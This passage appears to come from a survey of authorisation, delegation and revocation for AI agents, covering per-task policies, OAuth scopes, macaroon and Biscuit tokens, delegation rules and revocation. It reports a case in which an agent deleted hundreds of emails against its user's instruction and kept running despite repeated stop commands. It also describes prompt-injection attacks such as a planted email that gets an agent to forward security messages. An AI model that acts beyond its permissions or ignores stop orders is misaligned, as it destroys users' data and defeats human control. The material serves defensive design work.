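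*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context the developer has decided to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It does not receive the text of emails or web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. For each operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what pattern its arguments must match, and why. Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against the policy, so hostile text the agent reads later cannot change the limits.

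Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 email and file tasks with an agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, 12.0 under Conseca, and none under a policy that banned all changes. It completed fewer tasks under Conseca than with no policy because Conseca denied steps that a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent failed to find another way.

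In return, the agent became harder to misdirect. The researchers planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mailbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to do the tasks in urgent emails. The trial was small and used tasks the researchers wrote themselves, but it suggests that a policy for each task can stop some actions a fixed policy would have to allow.

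Conseca assumes that the trusted context contains enough information to predict what the agent will need, but often it doesn't. If a user asks the agent to carry out the requests in a manager's email, the model has to write the policy without reading the email. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), also predicts the necessary authority before any untrusted text arrives, so it has a similar problem.

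### Matching permissions to a plan

MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, present, waits until the agent has a plan. It starts with the scopes that a service already offers through OAuth and lists the operations each one allows. If everything that scope *s*₁ allows is also allowed by *s*₂, MiniScope places *s*₁ below *s*₂ in a hierarchy. The agent then submits the operations it intends to perform, and a solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Writing *x*ᵥ = 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise, it has to

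minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

subject to the condition that, for every operation in the plan, at least one selected scope allows it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give an agent more access than choosing one scope for the whole task. Suppose the purchasing agent needs to look up a price and place an order. A supplier's "prices" scope allows three operations including the lookup, its "orders" scope allows four others including the order, and its "buying" scope allows five including both. Taking "prices" and "orders" gives the agent seven operations, while "buying" gives it five. Scopes often overlap in practice. Of the 37 operations that Google Calendar offers, 24 can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

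If the plan needs permissions the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user for them. The user can grant them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before passing it on. Because the scopes the solver chooses always cover the submitted plan, a task should fail for lack of access only if the user refuses or the agent departs from its plan.

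Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and compared the solver with language models that chose scopes for the same plans. Commercial models matched the solver in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. For plans that used several services, the scopes GPT 5 chose allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. Models sometimes chose scopes too narrow for the plan to work. Commercial models rarely did this except with Microsoft's Outlook, where the scope names are misleading. The name of the scope for reading and writing mail suggests that it includes everything in the scope for reading mail, but it does not. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, while using a model to choose scopes added about six cents to the cost of each request that used several services.

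This comparison assumes the solver's answer is correct, so it can't show that the solver minimises the right thing. Counting operations ranks a scope with ten ways to read a catalogue as worse than one whose only operation deletes the account. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures, but somebody would have to decide how much worse deletion is than reading. The solver was more clearly useful when they applied it to finished products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which links the assistant to a mailbox, offered only read access but had requested permissions for 50 operations, including deleting mail, when 32 would have been enough.

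MiniScope also assumes that the plan is reasonable. If the purchasing agent proposes uploading the firm's order history, the solver will find the smallest scope that allows it, and only the user can object. MiniScope also can't make a permission narrower than the service's own scopes, so an agent with permission to send mail can still send it to the wrong person.

### Matching scopes to the meaning of a task

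Other systems compare the access an agent requests with what the user asked for. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a trusted intermediary records the user's original words and sends them to the authorisation server. When the agent requests access to tools, a language model at the server compares the task with each tool's name and description and judges whether the tool is suitable. The server issues a token for the tools that pass. If the user asks for a list of search services and the agent also requests permission to list company subscriptions, the server should leave out the second permission.

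El Helou and colleagues also tested a method in which the model describes an ideal tool for the task instead of giving a direct judgement. The server converts this description and those of the real tools into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It grants the request only if the requested tool is the closest match and is close enough. This method approved 55% of the tools that single-tool tasks needed, so it would have stopped many agents from doing permitted work.

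The direct method did much better on simple tasks. With GPT-4o as the judge, it approved 99% of the necessary tools when a task needed one, 82% when it needed two and 57% when it needed three. Whole tasks are affected more, because a task usually fails if even one tool is missing. If the errors were independent, an agent would receive all three tools in 0.57³, or about 19%, of the three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues' own combined measure of wrongful denial reached 78%. The judge also approved tools that weren't needed, which made up about a fifth of its approvals for three-tool tasks.

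Newer models would probably do better, but part of the problem was how the instructions were worded. On a public dataset whose tasks often read like a list of separate actions, the same judge approved 86% of the tools in three-tool tasks. The lower figure came from tasks that El Helou and colleagues wrote to imply the tools without naming them, as people tend to do when talking to an assistant.

*CAPMAS* (2026) applies a similar check later in the process. Its token contains the user's original query, and the system that controls access compares each request with that query. In the paper's example, an agent has broad permission to read company records and mistakenly tries to fetch the chief executive's salary. The permission covers the salary, but the system blocks the request because it does not fit the query. This check is useful when a service offers no scope narrow enough for the task.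 However, it depends on a model being able to distinguish a strange request from an unexpected but necessary one, and El Helou and colleagues' results suggest that this gets harder as tasks become more complicated.

Training may help agents request less access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to limit the tools and files it gives to the agents it delegates to. In one case, a lead agent checked a disputed boundary by handing satellite images, survey data and a legal definition to three other agents. The trained model gave each agent narrower access than the original model did, and the task still succeeded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge all such methods by wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by refusing everything,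 as Tsai and Bagdasarian's most restrictive policy did.

### When the translation is wrong

Several of these methods rely on a model to turn ordinary language into limits that a program can check. If the model misread the firm's 500-euro total as a limit on each order, the program would approve ten orders of 499 euros and record them all as compliant. If the model took "office supplies" to mean only stationery, the program would reject printer toner even if the agent explained that the office needed it. Conseca resists hostile text because its checks involve no interpretation, but for the same reason the checks cannot correct a mistake in the policy.

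One of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples has this weakness. The user asks the agent to find unread work emails and "respond to any that are urgent". The resulting policy lets the agent send mail only to addresses at work.com and only if the subject line contains the word "urgent", so it would block a reply to an urgent message headed "Server down". The policy's stated reason is that recipients must be on the user's list of work contacts, but its address pattern accepts every address at the company. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that users could approve a policy before the agent starts, but a busy user will probably read the stated reason without checking the pattern.

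If the firm put South and colleagues' proposed structured rules under version control, it could see which version applied to a disputed order, but not that the rules lacked a limit on total spending. A manager could find this error without understanding the code by testing the policy on three imaginary orders of 200 euros each. The third should fail, so if it passes, something is wrong.

Models also make mistakes when they classify tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a system that reads a tool's description and decides whether it spends money, deletes something, and so on. In a simulation where a user banned one kind of action at a time, the system failed to block 14% of the tools the ban should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools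 only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

### A study of rules written by users

If models misunderstand what people want, people could set the limits themselves. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

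One group approved or refused every action. For another group, Claude Sonnet 5 screened the actions beforehand, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, people in the remaining group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically. Yan fixed the category of every action in advance, so the classifier's errors did not affect the results.

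| Method of control | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Required actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Screening by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | At least 2.9% |

The last figure counts only the 11 of 385 required actions that "never" rules blocked, and participants may have refused others when asked. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The gap with the screened group was 14.5 points, but not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time either.

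The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action and 46% in the screened group. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under user-written rules. Every attempt to access private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of them without blocking any legitimate access, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

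Yan counts an action as overreach if it went beyond the original request, even if the participant later approved it. In law, however, a principal who clicks "allow" normally gives the agent actual authority. Some of the approvals were also sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many travellers would welcome. The study therefore measures how readily people extend an agent's authority as well as how well they defend its limits. Some evidence suggests that they extended it further than they had wanted. In the group with rules, participants approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

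Why this group approved more is unclear. Participants saw only the actions their own rules had sent back to them, and perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks. Nobody's money or messages were at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended, but the gap was slightly larger among the original participants. The four categories may have been too broad, since a traveller who wants a taxi but no lounge pass can't sensibly choose either "allow" or "never" for spending.

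### Consent fatigue

South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that they will approve them without reading them, a habit known as consent fatigue. Authorising an agent in advance avoids the interruptions, but the user must then grant access before anyone knows what the agent will need. Zhu and colleagues find the same tension in existing products. Some ask for approval before every call, some only before risky ones, and others once, when the user connects the service.

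Yan's results don't demonstrate consent fatigue, because the people who received the most prompts also blocked the most overreach. But 18 decisions in about 11 minutes are a weak test of what happens after months of use. In the screened group, seven of the ten actions that the model referred to participants were overreach, and participants still approved nearly half of them. Removing the harmless prompts won't help much if people don't treat the remaining ones as warnings.

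Grouping permissions can reduce how often users are asked for confirmation. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of someone using an agent with Gmail, and MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. When a language model played the user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as a system that asked about each operation separately. The simulated users could not get tired or bored, so the figures measure the number of interruptions and not the quality of the decisions.

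Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. Zhou and Zhang would group the operations that carry out a single decision and let one approval cover them as long as its conditions hold. The office manager could then approve "300 euros of paper from this supplier, delivered by Thursday" once, instead of confirming the stock check, the order and the payment separately. If the price rose to 340 euros before the agent paid, the approval would no longer apply and the agent would have to ask again.

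## How authority is narrowed as it is passed on

The purchasing agent may start a helper agent to buy printer paper while it compares toner prices, or engage a specialist agent that another company runs. The helper needs a credential to pay with. The easiest solution is to give it a copy of the purchasing agent's own token, but the helper could then spend the firm's whole 500 euros at any of the three suppliers, when its job is to buy 100 euros' worth of paper from one of them.

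Attenuation means using one credential to derive another that allows no more than the first, and usually less. South lists the lack of clear mechanisms for attenuation as one of the risks that arise when agents start other agents. A request may then reach the bank through a delegation chain of several agents. The bank needs to know the last agent's limits and trace them back to the office manager who approved the spending. This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations that share no login system.

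### Subagents in law

Agency law has long dealt with agents who pass on their work. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to carry out functions that the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Suppose a firm hires an estate agency to sell a warehouse, and the agency engages a freelance negotiator who tells a buyer the lowest price the firm will accept. The firm can hold the agency responsible even if the firm has never heard of the negotiator. By contrast, an office manager who recruits an employee for the firm is not responsible for the employee's mistakes merely because of having recruited them, since both are the firm's own agents.

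The law also attenuates authority, since an agent cannot give a subagent more actual authority than the agent itself has. But the law relies mainly on holding the appointing agent responsible for what the subagent does. An estate agency that has to pay for a negotiator's mistakes has a good reason to choose and supervise negotiators carefully. The purchasing agent has no such incentive, so the limits in the helper's token matter more than they would for a human subagent.

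### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, whose authority the holder can narrow without asking the service that issued it. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a signature that lets the holder add caveats but not remove them. The signature comes from a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone who has the key can compute the string, but it is infeasible to recover the key from the string.

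Suppose the firm's bank issues a macaroon to the purchasing agent. The bank chooses a secret root key *K* and hashes an identifier with it. It then hashes each caveat in turn, using the previous result as the key. The purchasing agent continues this chain of hashes when it prepares a macaroon for the helper.

| Added by | Text | Signature after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Grant 7431 | *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, text) |
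| Bank | Payee is supplier A, B or C | *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, text) |
| Bank | Grant 7431 spends at most 500 euros in total | *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, text) |
| Bank | Time is before Friday at 17:00 | *s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂, text) |
| Purchasing agent | Payee is supplier A | *s*₄ = *H*(*s*₃, text) |
| Purchasing agent | The "paper" job spends at most 100 euros in total | *s*₅ = *H*(*s*₄, text) |

The purchasing agent receives the identifier, the bank's three caveats and *s*₃, but not *K* or the earlier signatures. It adds its own two caveats, which it can do without contacting the bank, and sends the helper the identifier, all five caveats and *s*₅.

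When the helper tries to pay, the bank recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₅. If the two match, it checks that the payment satisfies every caveat. A helper that deleted the 100-euro caveat would have to present *s*₄, which it never received and cannot work out from *s*₅. If it changed "100" to "400", the bank's final hash would no longer match *s*₅. The helper could add a caveat with a limit of 400 euros, but the payment would still have to satisfy the 100-euro one.

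The spending caveats need careful wording because the bank does not learn of the helper's macaroon until the helper uses it. If the last caveat were only "at most 100 euros in total", the bank might apply it to the whole grant. The helper could then buy nothing once the purchasing agent had spent 100 euros elsewhere. If the caveat includes a label such as "paper", the bank can start a separate count for the helper's payments while still counting them towards the 500 euros.

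Caveats can also require someone else's approval, a feature that Birgisson and colleagues regard as their main innovation. For example, the purchasing agent may want the accounts department's approval service to confirm the helper's order. The purchasing agent creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the macaroon. It encrypts one with the macaroon's current signature, which the bank can recompute to open that copy. Only the approval service can open the other, which also contains the condition to check. The helper takes this copy to the approval service, which checks the order and returns a second macaroon signed with the new key. The bank pays only if it receives both macaroons, and it doesn't need any existing relationship with the approval service.

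A macaroon is a bearer token, usable by anyone who holds it, unless a caveat ties it to something like a network address or a private key. The purchasing agent also keeps its own wider macaroon. It can use attenuation to give the helper less authority, but nothing prevents it from carelessly sending the original.

### Biscuit tokens and public keys

Only the bank can verify its macaroons. Verification requires the key *K*, which the bank can't safely give to suppliers because anyone who has it can also forge macaroons without the caveats. A supplier that receives the helper's macaroon with an order can read the 100-euro limit but can't tell whether the macaroon is genuine, so it is less useful as notice of the agent's limits.

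The French hosting company Clever Cloud designed Biscuit, a token that supports the same kind of narrowing with public-key signatures. The company's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that the designers wanted to reproduce macaroons with public-key cryptography. The issuer signs the token's first block with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

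Under the current Biscuit specification, each further block uses a temporary key pair. The bank puts the public key of a new pair in the block it signs and gives the purchasing agent the private key. The purchasing agent uses that private key to sign a second block, which contains the helper's limits and the public key of another new pair, and gives the helper the matching private key. The helper can add a third block, but it can't replace the second because it never received the key that signed it. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can add further blocks, but anyone who has the sealed token can still pass it on unchanged.

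Biscuit also provides a common language for restrictions. A macaroon's caveat is just a string of bytes, so each service has to invent its own way of writing and testing caveats, which Clever Cloud found awkward. Biscuit uses a form of Datalog, a logic language in which an issuer can write a condition such as "the payee is A and the amount is at most 100". Biscuit is now a project of the Eclipse Foundation, a software non-profit, and reached version 6.0.0 in June 2025. With a Biscuit, the supplier could verify that the limit on an order was genuine, but it still couldn't enforce the firm's 500-euro total by itself.

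### Token exchange through a central server

The purchasing agent could instead ask a central server to make the helper's token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to do this. The purchasing agent sends the server a token that identifies the office manager, on whose behalf it is asking, and can add one that identifies the helper. It can also request a scope for the new token and name the service where the helper will use it. The server checks the tokens it received, applies its own policy and issues the new token, which lasts one minute in one of the standard's examples.

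The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues allows the server to issue a narrower token but leaves the decision to the server's policy. A badly configured server could therefore give the helper more access than the purchasing agent had. To widen its access under a macaroon, the helper would have to break the hash function, whereas the limit under token exchange depends on the operator configuring the server correctly.

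In return, the server can refuse an unfamiliar helper during any handover it takes part in, or stop issuing tokens once an agent has started too many helpers. As South observes, this keeps policy in one place and makes access simpler to withdraw, but each exchange takes time. This best suits a firm whose agents and services all trust the same server. Macaroons and Biscuits are more practical when an agent has to pass on authority without contacting the issuer.

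The choice of token also affects what the bank can see. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, in which the helper's token identifies only the office manager, from delegation, in which it names both the manager and the helper. If the helper hands the work to another agent, the server can nest the helper's name inside the new agent's entry, which builds up a history. But the standard makes these earlier names "informational only", and a service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. If the bank learned that somebody had taken over the purchasing agent, the standard would not let it refuse the helper's payment merely because that agent appeared in the history.

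### The AGENTCAP rule

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give an exact rule for narrowing a token. AGENTCAP is software that sits between agents and their tools. It issues a short-lived signed token for each action it approves, then checks that token before it forwards the call. An agent that holds a token can delegate to another agent in the same session if the policy lets agents of its type delegate to agents of the other's type. Let *a*, *r*, *b*, *e* and *d* be the parent token's action, resource, budget, expiry and remaining depth, and let the same letters with a prime mark stand for the child's. The child token is valid only if

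*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

The budget is a number of calls, and the depth is the number of times that agents can still pass the authority on. Suppose the purchasing agent's token allows five payments to supplier A until 17:00, with a depth of two. The helper's token might allow one payment until 15:00, with a depth of one. The helper could then give another agent a token with a depth of zero, which that agent could not pass on. Because no token can allow more than its parent, the last token can never allow more than the original. AGENTCAP verifies this by working backwards from the last token, checking every signature and comparing each token with its parent.

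The rule does not fit the firm's limits very well. A budget of one payment does not restrict its size, so another part of the policy would have to enforce the 100-euro limit. If the purchasing agent's token treated the three suppliers as a single resource, the agent could not narrow it to supplier A, because the resource has to stay the same. The firm would need a separate token for each supplier from the start. A macaroon is more flexible, since its holder can add any condition that the bank can test.

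However, more flexible limits can be harder to compare. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes delegation chains whose tokens can limit things such as a transaction's purpose. Services check that each grant is narrower than the one before it, but what counts as narrower is "domain-specific". A service might have to decide whether "desk equipment" is narrower than "office supplies". Macaroons avoid this problem because the bank tests the payment against both conditions without comparing them with each other.

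Suresh and Gao evaluated AGENTCAP on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two benchmarks that plant hostile text in the material an agent reads.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AGENTCAP | Successful attacks with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, without | User's task completed under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
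| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

These are good results against hostile text, but they are limited evidence about attenuation. The benchmarks mainly test whether an outsider can misdirect an agent, and AGENTCAP has other defences against that, such as rejecting a payment if the recipient's name appeared only in an untrusted document. Suresh and Gao tested delegation separately in small scenarios of their own, where AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This confirms that the software applies the rule in those cases, but it doesn't show how the rule would perform with many agents doing real work. They leave delegation between different organisations' agents to future work.

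The results also depend on policies that the researchers wrote by hand from the descriptions of the tools and tasks. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because a policy left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled. Others needed only a written reply, which AGENTCAP does not check. When there was no attack, AGENTCAP lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

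The checks are fast: the median time to verify a chain of three delegations was about 151 microseconds. On the older server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while creating an RSA key pair, an older kind of public-key credential, took 54,000. Speed was a strong argument for macaroons in 2014, but it matters much less now, particularly for an agent that takes several seconds to choose paper.

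### Recording who passed authority to whom

If the helper orders the wrong goods, the firm will want to know who engaged it and what authority it received. Zhou and Zhang describe AIP, a system that uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to individual uses of a tool. A credential for one order of ten boxes of paper could not be used to order a chair, and an auditor could match the paper order to the credential that allowed it.

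A longer chain needs a record of every step. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft for the IETF, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (May 2026) proposed a way to make the history in exchanged tokens reliable enough for services to act on. Each new agent joins the end of the chain, and nobody may insert, remove or reorder the earlier ones. In the "declared" version, services rely on the authorisation server to report the chain correctly. In the "verified" version, each agent also signs a proof that ties its step to the accepted steps before it and to the intended recipient of the next token. If the company that runs the helper later denied that its agent had taken part, the firm could point to a signature made with the helper's key.

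In both versions, the authorisation server can show the next recipient every agent in the chain, a selection of them, or only the current one. Paper suppliers, for example, have no obvious need to know which consultancy's agent advised the firm on prices. The server can keep the full record for a later investigation.

The format for recording the delegation chain is not settled. Prasad and colleagues revised their draft in June, and that version expires on 17 December 2026. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes a different field for the chain, and another IETF draft links the agents' signed proofs with hashes. Firms that want to trace authority across companies will need those companies to support the same format.

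A chain of this kind would supply much of the evidence needed to settle a dispute about subagency, since it shows which agent appointed which. It does not narrow the authority, however, and an accurate chain might show that the purchasing agent gave the helper its entire budget.

### Five helpers and one budget

The AGENTCAP rule compares each child token only with its parent. Suppose a system applied the same rule to money, and the purchasing agent gave each of five helpers a 500-euro token derived from its own 500-euro token. Every child would satisfy *b*′ ≤ *b*, yet the helpers could spend

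5 × 500 = 2,500 euros

between them. If each helper then created five more, the 25 new tokens would be worth 12,500 euros. The limit on depth ends the chain eventually, but it does not restrict how many children each agent can have. The same thing happens with a limit on the number of calls. South recommends such limits as a way of bounding the damage when nobody can cancel a token in time, but they do this only if the helpers' calls all count towards the same number.

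The firm could require the purchasing agent to divide its budget. If it keeps *b*₀ euros for itself and gives *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ to its helpers, the limits have to satisfy

*b*₀ + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ 500.

Cash works this way, because the purchasing agent no longer has a banknote once it gives it away. But tokens are easy to copy, so somebody has to record each division and reduce the purchasing agent's limit. A central server can do this when it issues the helpers' tokens. An agent that derives macaroons on its own computer can promise to divide the budget correctly, but the bank can't verify this from any one macaroon, because it contains no information about the others. Dividing the budget can also leave money idle. If the paper helper spends only 60 of its 100 euros, the toner helper can't use the other 40 until someone reassigns them.

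Alternatively, the bank could keep one running total for the original grant, as it would for a single agent with several tokens. In the macaroon example, every helper's macaroon begins with grant 7431 and includes the 500-euro caveat, which no helper can remove, so together the helpers can spend no more than 500 euros, even if each has a personal limit of 500. They can share the money flexibly, although one that buys early may leave nothing for the rest. This arrangement is probably better for the firm because all its payments go through one bank.

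A total budget is harder to enforce when the spending goes through several services. In Subramanian and Sengupta's main example, a traveller gives an agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a holiday. Atlas passes $1,500 to a flight agent and engages others for hotels, restaurants and local transport. If it gave the hotel agent $4,000, each grant would be narrower than the original, but together they would total $5,500. The airline and the hotel could each verify the chain they received without discovering the excess. An actor chain would not reveal it either, because Prasad and colleagues record separate branches of a task in separate tokens and leave auditors to piece them together.

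A shared count also has to work when requests arrive at the same time. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets across a session, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time. Five helpers may well pay within the same second, so the service would again have to reserve the money before approving each payment.

Human agents can also exploit a badly designed spending limit, but an employee told to spend 500 euros who gave five assistants 500 euros each could hardly claim to have followed the instruction. A court would compare the total with what the firm had asked for, and under section 3.15 an agent who appointed five subagents would be responsible for all of them. A token system catches the excess only if it has a rule about the total.

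Permissions that are not amounts can combine in a similar way. One helper may be allowed to read the firm's supplier contracts and another to email outsiders. Neither can leak a contract alone, but the first can send the text to the second, which can email it out. AGENTCAP's policies can forbid combinations of permissions within a session, and its analysis tool looks for combinations that would leak data. Someone still has to recognise in advance that the combination is dangerous.

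### What attenuation leaves unchecked

Attenuation limits what a helper can do with its token, but it does not guarantee that the helper will do its job well. A helper with 100 euros to spend at supplier A may buy paper that does not fit the printer. A helper pursuing its own aims may spend the full amount on something the firm does not want. Attenuation still helps by limiting the firm's direct loss from these payments to 100 euros, but the bank would verify either order as correctly authorised.

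A helper can also cause losses without using its own token. Suppose the purchasing agent gives a price-comparison helper permission only to read catalogues. The helper reports that supplier C is cheapest when supplier A charges half as much, and the purchasing agent accepts this and orders from C with its own 500-euro token. The helper's credential was as narrow as the task allowed, but its bad advice affected how the purchasing agent used a much broader one. To prevent this, the purchasing agent would have to check the prices itself or ask another source, and so take back some of the work it had delegated.

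## How authority is taken back

On Wednesday morning, the office manager notices that the purchasing agent is ordering toner for a printer the firm no longer owns. The agent's token is valid until Friday at 17:00, but the manager wants the agent to stop now. Revocation means ending a credential's validity before it expires. To revoke the token, the manager has to get the bank to stop accepting it. Instructing the agent to stop does not revoke the token.

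### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her email inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program she had installed on a computer at home, and had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the record of the conversation, a step known as compaction. By Yue's account, this removed her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting email.

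The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts with a description of the screenshot. Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on running commands, and one of its notes was to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she killed its processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's later reply that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This reply conflicts with Yue's explanation, but it is weak evidence, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's account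 of itself is.

Yue's messages were text for the software and its model to interpret. They did not change the agent's access to the mail service, so its commands kept working. If she had withdrawn that access at the mail service, the commands would have failed as soon as the change took effect, however the model interpreted her messages. OpenClaw (2026) soon released a test version that recognises more stop commands, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and ignores exclamation marks at the end. But the phrase still has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting my email" might not count.

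Stop buttons can also fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five of them let a person approve an action before it happens, and in all five, pausing one action for approval did not pause others that had started alongside it. An email could go out while a manager was still deciding whether to approve a payment. Some cancelled tools also finished their work after the framework had reported them cancelled. With live models, an action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This did not happen on simulated customer service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

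Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents, a tool server that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", as *Airlock* (2026) notes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which no new tool should start after a stop, the software should withdraw any open requests for approval, and helpers should stop too. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. It blocked all the failures in the tests, but only if the agent had no way around it.

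### Expiry, lists and live checks

The simplest way to end access is to issue tokens that expire quickly. The bank could give the purchasing agent a five-minute token and keep renewing it while the manager's grant stands. The manager can then end the agent's access by telling the authorisation server to stop renewing, without notifying the payment service. However, the last token works until it expires. Each agent also has to renew 12 times an hour, and if the authorisation server is down for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it stops working.

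The issuer could instead publish a revocation list, which contains the identifiers of cancelled credentials. Services download the list at intervals and refuse any credential on it. They can keep using their last copy during an outage, so this method interferes less with permitted work. But if a service downloads the list once an hour and the manager revokes the token a minute after a download, the token works for another 59 minutes. More frequent downloads shorten the delay but increase the load.

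A service can also check the token with the issuer each time an agent uses it, so revocation applies from the next request. This adds a short delay to every request and makes every request depend on the issuer. If the issuer does not respond, the service must either refuse legitimate requests or accept tokens that may have been revoked. Many services reduce the load by caching each response for a few minutes, during which a revoked token can still work.

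In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) take permissions out of the agent's token. Their system keeps a live graph of relationships and checks it before each action. An agent may open a document only if some person may open it, an unbroken chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the document. Deleting any of these links ends the agent's access at the next check, unless another complete set of links supports it. Because the chain starts with a person's own permission, an agent also loses access when that person does. If an office manager moved to another job, agents that relied on the manager's permissions would lose access without anyone having to find their tokens.

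In Ibrahim and Li's tests, which used graphs with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took 2 to 7 milliseconds and the median update took 4 to 9. Adding agents to the largest graphs roughly doubled the average time for a check but raised the median by only about 30%, so a minority of checks became much slower. The bigger drawback is that every service must consult one central system. A firm can arrange this for its own documents, but its bank and three suppliers are unlikely to rely on the firm's graph for their own decisions.

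### The exposure window

The time between an agent's first wrong act and the moment it can do no more is the exposure window. If the agent performs *r* acts a minute, the firm takes *t*ₙ minutes to notice, and revocation takes *t*ᵣ minutes to take effect, the agent can perform

*N* = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ᵣ)

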